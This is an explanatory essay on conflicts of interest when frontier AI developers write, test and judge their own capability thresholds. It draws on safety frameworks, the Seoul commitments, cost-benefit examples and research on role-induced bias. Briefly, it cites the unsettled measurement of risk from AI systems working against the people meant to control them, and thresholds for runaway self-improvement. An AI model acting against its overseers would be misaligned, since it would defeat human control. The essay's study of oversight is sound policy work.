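# Conflicts of interest when frontier AI developers set their own capability thresholds

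## Developer safety frameworks and the meaning of a conflict of interest

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, a growing number of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their own models, such as help with making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that the developer sets in advance. The developer commits to have stronger safeguards ready when a model reaches a threshold, or to stop.

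The company that builds and sells the model also sets the capability threshold, tests the model against it and decides what the results mean. This gives the company a conflict of interest, as writers on medical ethics defined the term decades ago. Their definition doesn't require anyone to have behaved badly.

### The life of one rule

The basic rule is that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through one such rule in detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He defines this more precisely than most companies do. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and with the model's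 help has a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. His Y requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice, and to store the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run) where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. Under this rule, a developer that can't yet do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

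The wording of a capability threshold matters a lot. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an AI evaluation nonprofit, collects the passages in use in December 2025. Anthropic had set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, which it labels "High", was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. The two companies were worried about roughly the same thing, but neither quantified how much help would meet its threshold.

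Next the developer tests the model. To settle the question, researchers would have to give a group of novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and see who manages to make and release a weapon. That experiment is impossible to run, so Karnofsky describes substitutes, from realistic and expensive to cheap and rough. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless pathogen with similar difficulties. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, to learn where novices get stuck. Or they can quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was the most common approach when he wrote. Because the quiz is easier than the real task, it is informative mainly when the model does badly. A model that fails probably can't help someone make a weapon, but passing doesn't show that it can. Even a bad score needs checking, since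 the same model may do much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance.

The next step is the crossing determination, the decision that a model has, has not or may have reached the threshold. No score produces this decision automatically. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a given model has the dangerous ability, so whoever decides has to choose how much doubt to accept. One option is a buffer, which means the developer introduces the safeguards when tests put the model near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed. Pistillo (2025) observes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* that frameworks use capability as a proxy for risk, so even a correct answer about what the model can do does not establish how much harm would follow.

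If the developer decides that the model has crossed a threshold, it turns to its safeguards, which lower the risk from a capable model by training it to refuse, monitoring requests, restricting access, and guarding the weights. The usual check is red teaming, in which a team tries to get the forbidden help out of the protected model and approves the safeguards only if the attempt fails. The company then releases the model or holds it back. OpenAI commits to holding back a model that has reached "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, a phrase that leaves the company about as much room for judgment as "meaningful" did at the start of the process.

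### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what a good framework should cover: which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections would contain them, how the developer will test for them, whether it will pause if the protections lag behind, and how outsiders can verify that it is doing these things. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month after publication, it edited the page because readers worried that people would see the proposal as a substitute for regulation.

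Anthropic was the first company to adopt a safety framework. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the policy to 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, and describes the company as acting "unilaterally". OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024.

Governments then took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each signatory sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. The signatory then checks whether its models have breached them and carries on "only if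 they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where "they" refers to the companies. If nothing can reduce the risk enough, the signatory promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The Seoul scheme gives outsiders a role but does not firmly require it. Companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, so a company could meet this commitment by explaining that none of them do.

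Each signatory was to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. In the latest full count, from December 2025, METR found that twelve had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six of the others had published nothing of the kind, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some signatories still lacked a full framework in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called on Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish one, along with Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

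Safety frameworks differ considerably in what they contain. By METR's reading, all twelve described deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only nine contained capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven included an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers more harshly. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median. The paper's main criticism is that the frameworks are vague, so an outsider often can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Frameworks also change often (Anthropic's has reached version 3.4), so any quotation from one needs a date.

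### A condition, not an accusation

In the standard account, saying that a developer has a conflict of interest does not accuse it of bad faith. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, set out that account for doctors and medical researchers in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), which separates a professional's primary interest from secondary ones. The primary interest is the purpose of the activity, such as the welfare of patients or the soundness of research. Secondary interests are whatever else the professional stands to get out of the decision, including money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are legitimate, and rules concentrate on money mainly because it is easy to measure.

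Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances in which experience with similar cases gives people reason to believe there is a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about the primary one. A surgeon who owns shares in an implant maker therefore has a conflict before choosing an implant, and still has it after choosing the right one. If the shares do sway the choice, Thompson regards that as a different and worse offence, possibly negligence or dishonesty. A US Institute of Medicine committee built on this work in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which describes a finding of conflict as a judgment about the situation, not the person in it.

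People with a conflict of interest often say that they would never let money influence them. Thompson replies that outsiders can't check this, and that decision-makers don't always know their own motives. A better answer is to ask to be judged on the decision rather than on one's finances. But most of the people whom the decision affects can't assess it, and experts who could may only be able to do so after the damage has occurred. The Institute of Medicine committee added that many decisions have plausible reasons on several sides, so whether others accept the result depends on whether they trust the person who made it. Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold looks much like this kind of decision.

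The comparison between doctors and AI companies isn't perfect, because a doctor's duty to patients comes with the profession, whereas a company exists in large part to earn money. Revenue is still a secondary interest when a company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the purpose of that decision is public safety, whatever the company's other purposes are. Developers accepted this when they published frameworks and signed the commitments at Seoul. A safety-minded developer could object that staying at the frontier is itself good for safety, so there is a primary interest on both sides of the decision. That may be true, but when the same choice serves both the mission and revenue, nobody, including the people deciding, can easily tell which weighed more.

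Conflicts of interest vary in severity. For Thompson, a conflict is more severe the more likely the secondary interest is to sway the decision, which depends on the size of the gain, the closeness of the tie and the latitude of the person deciding. It is also more severe the more harm could follow, and the less the decision-maker answers to independent and effective reviewers. Developers have considerable latitude. The UK government has recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Pistillo collects criticisms that existing thresholds fall short of this. For example, reasonable observers could differ over what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first framework. The potential harm is clearly great, since the frameworks exist to deal with catastrophes.

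Medicine has a few remedies for conflicts of interest. Disclosure tells people about the interest, though they may be unable to act on the information. Management keeps the conflicted person involved under restrictions, such as supervision by an independent body. Thompson warns that this becomes mere permission unless the oversight is sustained and independent. Prohibition removes the person from the decision. He accepts that the drawbacks of removal are sometimes too great. For example, the scientist who discovered a treatment and holds the patent may have to help design the trial for the results to be valid. Developers can make a similar case for staying involved, since they have the model first and employ people who know how to get the most out of it.

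### Rule-writer, examiner, judge and beneficiary

A developer with a safety framework has four roles at once. As rule-writer, it chooses which dangers to cover and words the thresholds. As examiner, it designs and runs the tests. As judge, it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its own safeguards are adequate. It is also the beneficiary, because it earns money from the models it approves.

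Developers are fairly open about their discretion in the frameworks that METR excerpts. Microsoft says it kept its thresholds qualitative because they "offer important flexibility". An internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI approves the threat models (accounts of how harm could occur) that its thresholds depend on. Amazon's development team applies "appropriate safeguards" once evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still set their own thresholds.

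A conflict of interest is worse when one developer holds all of these roles than when it holds only one, because the discretion adds up. A developer in a hurry can word the threshold a little higher, test a little less hard, read an ambiguous result as reassuring, or judge its filters generously, and any of these may be enough to get the model released without falsifying a test. Each choice will look reasonable, and may well be. An auditor who checked only the test scores would miss most of these choices.

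Under the frameworks, the company makes the final decision, although different employees hold the different roles and outside testers sometimes help with the evaluation.

This conflict of interest is popularly called grading your own homework. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, observed that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it and said that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The phrase captures the developer's roles as examiner and judge but leaves out its role as rule-writer. When pupils mark their own homework, a teacher has still set the questions and can mark the answers again. The developer also writes the questions, chooses the pass mark and can revise both before the next model, so a second marker could confirm that every answer was scored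 correctly without learning whether the questions were hard enough.

The homework comparison also gets the direction of the incentive wrong. Pupils want high marks, but a developer that hopes to release a model without expensive safeguards is better off when the model scores low on dangerous abilities. A low score is also easy to get, since a half-hearted attempt at elicitation will produce one. And unlike homework, some of the gravest risks have no agreed standard to mark against yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure the risk of an AI system working against the people who are supposed to control it, and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims has run ahead of the science. An honest outside evaluator would have the same difficulty measuring that risk.

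## What a developer stands to lose or gain by declaring a threshold crossed

A developer that can't be sure whether a new model has reached a capability threshold still has to decide. Declaring the threshold crossed brings immediate expenses, while saying the model falls short hurts the developer only if something goes wrong later.

### What declaring costs

The fullest inside account of these burdens comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company turned on a stronger set of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed little risk of helping novices make chemical and biological weapons. It did this as a precaution and hadn't shown that the model was dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its framework, describes what the safeguards involved. Engineers had to build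 classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) into the production systems and keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and checked that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same filters. Much of this depended on busy people with other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

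Anthropic could build those safeguards. Its next thresholds, for more serious weapons capabilities and for automating AI research, would have required it to protect the model's weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

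A developer that waits also falls behind those that don't. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that investors and computing providers would reject safety commitments that cut into returns, because training a frontier model can cost billions of dollars. On this view, even a developer sincerely worried about safety has to act like a profit maximiser to keep its funding. Gallagher doesn't cite a case in which an investor blocked a declaration, so this remains an argument about incentives. Still, a company that will need more money next year can take investors' wishes into account without being threatened.

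### What staying quiet costs

A developer that wrongly decides a model is below the threshold could face lawsuits if the model then contributes to a disaster. However, it can't pay out more than it owns, and the damage from a large enough disaster would exceed that. Fines are small by comparison. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. In spring 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or roughly $1 million every 26 minutes.

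Reputation may matter more. Karnofsky originally hoped that safety frameworks would lead companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set in public. This only works if outsiders can see the failure. They can see a delayed release at once, but a mistaken finding that a model is below the threshold may stay hidden until somebody misuses the model.

Employees see more than outsiders do, and they can leave. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Losing a senior researcher to a competitor hurts a developer. But Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities in general, and it is harder to know how many people would resign over one debatable test result.

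Accounting firms faced a similar trade-off before the scandals of the early 2000s. They had reason to fear lawsuits and disgrace if they approved false accounts. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) doubt that such distant and uncertain threats can outweigh the immediate reward of keeping a client happy. They cite research showing that people tend to prefer a chance of a larger loss later to a certain loss now. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had an internal group responsible for upholding professional standards. Senior management overruled the group on Enron, and the firm did not survive the scandal.

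The same scandals led to new regulation, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Two years earlier, the big accounting firms had successfully lobbied against stricter rules on auditor independence. A developer might likewise expect a disaster it caused to lead to tougher laws, but those laws would also apply to its rivals, so it would bear only part of the burden.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed would delay a release and cost the developer $400 million. If the model is dangerous, releasing it without the delay would cause a disaster that costs society $40 billion, of which the developer would bear $2 billion through lawsuits and lost business. The delay would prevent the disaster. Let *p* be the developer's honest estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous.

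Declaring costs the developer $400 million. Releasing costs it *p* × $2 billion on average. A developer that cares only about its own finances will therefore declare when

*p* × $2 billion > $400 million, or *p* > 20 percent.

Society bears the whole $40 billion, so it would want a declaration when

*p* × $40 billion > $400 million, or *p* > 1 percent.

If the chance of danger is between 1 and 20 percent, the developer releases a model that society would want it to hold back. It can do this without deceiving anyone about that chance. The developer's cutoff is twenty times society's because society's loss is twenty times the developer's. Making the delay cheaper lowers both cutoffs but does not change their ratio. If the delay cost $100 million, the cutoffs would be 5 percent for the developer and 0.25 percent for society.

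Suppose that declaring also brings publicity worth $100 million, because customers conclude that a dangerous model must be powerful. The net cost of declaring falls to $300 million and the developer's cutoff to 15 percent. Society's cutoff stays at 1 percent if the publicity only moves customers from one company to another, so the gap narrows from 19 percentage points to 14. Publicity worth $380 million would close the gap, and with more than $400 million the developer would profit from declaring a harmless model dangerous.

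The table shows how other changes affect the result, each made separately to the original example.

| Change to the example | Developer declares above | Society wants a declaration above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 20% | 1% |
| Publicity worth $100 million | 15% | 1% |
| A certain $1 million fine after a disaster | 19.99% | 1% |
| Developer gives others' losses a tenth of the weight of its own | 6.9% | 1% |
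| Declaring costs the developer $3 billion | Never | 7.5% |
| Delay costs users $1.6 billion in lost benefits | 20% | 5% |
| Even odds that a rival causes the same disaster anyway | 20% | 2% |

The basic example leaves out what users lose while they wait. A model that speeds up drug research, for example, has value that the developer can't fully charge for. If the delay cost users $7.6 billion, society's cutoff would also be 20 percent and the conflict would disappear. Developers can fairly complain that outsiders ignore the cost of caution, but they would need to show that users' losses are this large.

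The example also leaves out what rivals do. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, a delay protects the public less, which raises society's cutoff. Competition also makes delay more expensive for the developer, because customers may leave for good. But society loses little when a customer switches to a similar product, so some of the $400 million shouldn't count in society's calculation.

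### Danger as advertising

Critics sometimes accuse AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their models to advertise them. In an early example, OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. The decision attracted a great deal of attention, and some researchers called it hype. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its fears turned out to be overstated, but an honestly cautious company could also have overestimated the risk and attracted the same publicity. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, since it had no commercial product to delay.

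A company loses very little by warning in general terms about the power of future AI, so the marketing explanation is most plausible for such warnings. But if a framework requires expensive safeguards once a particular model crosses a threshold, declaring the threshold crossed makes sense as advertising only if the publicity is worth more than the safeguards and any delay. Karnofsky's testimony counts against the marketing explanation in Anthropic's case, because he describes pressure, at the thresholds with the heaviest consequences, to find that models *lacked* dangerous capabilities.

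The ASL-3 decision is more open to suspicion, because Anthropic could bear the consequences. More than nine months later, after a large randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This would suggest exaggeration only if we expected most declarations to prove correct. In the worked example, society would want a developer to declare a threshold crossed whenever the chance of danger exceeded 1 percent. For models just above that cutoff, this rule would produce about 99 false alarms for each real danger. A declaration that proves unnecessary is therefore weak evidence of the developer's motive.

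A better test would compare sales and investment after releases with a declaration to those after releases of similarly capable models without one. Without such a comparison, the charge that declarations are marketing is plausible for warnings that commit the company to little, but weak for declarations that bind it to burdensome measures. The charge would become stronger if developers attached lighter consequences to their thresholds, because the publicity would then more easily outweigh them.

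### Pressure inside Anthropic

The framework that Anthropic used until February 2026 would have obliged the company to pause or slow down unilaterally if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky thought this could be "extremely damaging to the company" while doing the public little discernible good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

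This fits the row of the table in which the developer never declares. If a company would lose more by declaring than from its own share of the disaster, declaring is against its interest even when it is certain the model is dangerous. A commitment to stop is meant to protect the public, but it also gives the company more reason to conclude that it needn't stop. Karnofsky used this as an argument for dropping the pause commitment, and expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest about risk now that an unwelcome finding has milder consequences. Gallagher cites the same testimony as evidence that companies shouldn't write their own rules and judge their own compliance. Both agree that the pressure was real, but Karnofsky wants less to depend on the judgment, while Gallagher wants someone else to set the standards and verify the results.

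Karnofsky advised on the framework from inside the company, so he was well placed to notice the pressure, and companies don't usually like their employees to admit such things, which makes his admission more credible. But he had been pushing for about a year to change the framework, partly because of the pressure, so he had some motive to stress it. His reassurance that no unreasonable judgment resulted deserves less weight than the admission, because he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More importantly, he could be sincere and still be wrong, because people are bad at noticing this kind of bias in themselves.

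### Bias without bad faith

Psychologists and economists have measured how a person's role affects their judgment. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), a review of their own and colleagues' experiments, Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the effect to people giving more weight to evidence that suits them. People can do this without lying or even noticing.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran one such experiment with 49 pairs of business students. In each pair, they randomly made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating a settlement, each student guessed what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material, and earned money or course credit for accuracy, which gave them good reason to be objective. In the ordinary version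 of the experiment, plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle within half an hour, although both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes they held out.

The researchers asked the other pairs to write down the weaknesses in their own case first. The gap in their guesses shrank to $4,676, and only 4 percent failed to settle. In earlier work, just telling people about the bias had made no difference. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated a 1995 experiment from the same line of research and got largely similar results.

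People can become biased quickly and without a financial stake. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise in which 391 law students played the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or a judge in a mock Supreme Court argument. Most of them spent no more than 40 minutes on the case. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Reminding some students that they were now giving an opinion as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

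Experienced professionals may still favor the side they work for. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested for this in 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five hypothetical cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations of the disputed items leaned the same way, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect on approvals is modest, but a line in the instructions was enough to produce it. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its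 collapse and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, the same researchers recruited 112 members of the public to play the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus if they came close to independent experts' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was more than $4 million below the experts' valuation. Whether advisers received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business made no significant difference. If this holds for AI developers, taking away an evaluator's company shares wouldn't be enough to make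 the evaluator neutral, because working for one side can bias people by itself.

These experiments used short, artificial tasks. People who evaluate AI models may behave differently, because they can spend weeks on one model and often have to defend their reasoning to colleagues. Some also took the job because they worry about AI, and a person whose role is to look for danger might be biased towards finding it. The bias towards release should be stronger among those who answer for revenue or a launch date. Since listing weaknesses helped in the experiments, a developer could try to reduce bias by requiring its staff to write the best case that a model has crossed a threshold before concluding that it hasn't.

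Bias can also build up from one decision to the next. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call this "moral seduction". In their example, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful, so the auditor lets that pass too. By the fourth year the auditor and client are covering up together. Each model an AI developer releases may be only a little more capable than the last, so a team that placed the previous model just below a threshold has a similar reason to place the next one there.

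The same article warns against waiting for a "smoking gun". When American regulators held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, they looked for a memo or email proving deliberate corruption, and the accounting industry answered that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted. If the bias is unconscious, no such memo will exist. An investigator who found only sincere arguments for release in a developer's files still wouldn't know whether the developer had judged the model fairly.

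## Where the developer places the threshold

A developer's self-interest can influence a threshold before there is a model to test. The developer chooses which dangers the threshold covers, how capable a model must be to reach it, what to compare the model with, and how precisely to define these terms. Any of these choices can make a future model less likely to cross the threshold.

### Which dangers get a threshold

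If a developer's framework sets no threshold for a danger, no test result can trigger the framework's safeguards against it. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that models able to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but it put off defining a threshold for them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic dropped the category when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, without settling the question. The company still tests its models for these skills, but its policy does not require any safeguards in response to the results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have cyber thresholds.

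A cyber threshold could conflict with Anthropic's commercial interests, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software is usually good at the programming that customers pay for. This gives Anthropic a possible motive, but it doesn't show that the company acted on it.

In March 2025 Anthropic also left out highly persuasive AI, saying it didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object that poor understanding of a risk is no reason to think it small. They would accept the omission if Anthropic could support a claim that the chance of catastrophe from persuasive AI was below some stated figure. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, but they speak only for themselves.

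Others want a longer list for different reasons. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) include discrimination and economic disruption, and worry that a focus on weapons and other extreme misuse draws attention away from present harms. A developer has to limit its list somewhere, but it benefits from keeping the list short.

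### How much help with a weapon, and compared with what

Every major developer worries about biological weapons. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for them. The first covers existing weapons and people with little training. The second covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19. The table compares both with OpenAI's 2025 threshold for novices.

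| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, existing weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
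| OpenAI, "High" | Novices | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |

Anthropic's second threshold is more concrete than the other two, but it is also high. A model that made a skilled team's specialist twice as productive, without replacing the specialist, might not meet either of Anthropic's thresholds. This gap matters less while Anthropic keeps the safeguards it adopted for the lower threshold, as it says it will.

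The comparison point in the last column can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and that three successive models raise this to 4, 7 and 10 percent. Each model adds only three percentage points compared with its predecessor, which a developer might call insignificant. Compared with 2021, the third model makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed. A fixed date captures this cumulative increase, so OpenAI and Anthropic limited their own discretion by choosing one. However, OpenAI also considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose, which reintroduces a moving comparison.

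Thresholds also differ in whether they describe an ability or its consequences. Google DeepMind's 2025 cyber threshold applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's applies when a model can, for instance, automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. This might happen if the model was good at hacking but defenders were patching their systems quickly. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what the public cares about, but to apply it, the company must rely on its own guesses about attackers and defenders as well as test results. Meta's framework of February 2025 similarly depends on whether a model's capabilities would let an attacker "realize a threat scenario", and Meta identifies the scenarios.

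### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Several developers also have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress had accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

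The second case has four conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest the company has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. And the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

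Anthropic illustrates "double the rate" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains with 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold increase in "effective" scale. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the increase is

9 × 9 = 81-fold, and not 2 × 9 = 18-fold.

This is more demanding than it may sound. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, the other 27-fold has to come from algorithms. At their usual rate of 3-fold a year, that is three years' progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure, between two and three times the old pace, and considers how much more productive researchers would have to be to achieve it. Research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only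 labour increases, tripling the output takes 3 × 3 = 9 times the labour. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI may have to speed up researchers about 10-fold to sustain a doubled rate of progress. By then, a company's research would already have changed enormously.

The threshold is also harder to reach because AI that only offsets a slowdown doesn't count towards it. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI keeps it steady, then AI has doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, yet Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold met. Anthropic settled this in a July 2026 revision, reasoning that a steady trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That reasoning is coherent, but it means a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without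 crossing the threshold.

Commercial interest doesn't necessarily favour a high threshold for AI research capabilities. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets self-improving AI research as Anthropic's core business plan. A model's ability to help make a biological weapon doesn't attract customers, but investors may well welcome news that a company's research pace has doubled.

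### Who could check it

The developers that signed the Seoul commitments accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" (quoted in Raman and colleagues). That wording leaves open who should be able to make that assessment.

Outsiders can follow the published scores of Anthropic's released models, but to check the research threshold they would also need to know how good the unreleased models are, how much staff and computing power Anthropic has added, and what AI contributed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked from one figure that Anthropic had published, an 8-fold rise in the amount of code merged per day since 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was of equal quality, in all of Kwa's economic models coding agents appeared to have more than doubled researchers' output. But Anthropic's threshold concerns the rate of progress, which would far from double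 if researchers' output doubled.

The cause of a speed-up is even harder for outsiders to determine. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of an earlier jump in capability. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because publishing the details would reveal its research.

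METR had much better access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the 11 weeks a small METR team spent on Anthropic's internal performance data, computing and staffing records, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. A threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range, so even a well-informed checker might not have known for certain whether Anthropic had crossed it.

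The public can't repeat METR's assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that the evidence could help competitors, which is a believable reason but also a commercial one.

The word "expect" makes checking even harder. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains why a cautious policy would allow this. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders can't test its forecast.

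### Could developers be more precise?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper from the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and reasons for each score. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would reach 54 percent.

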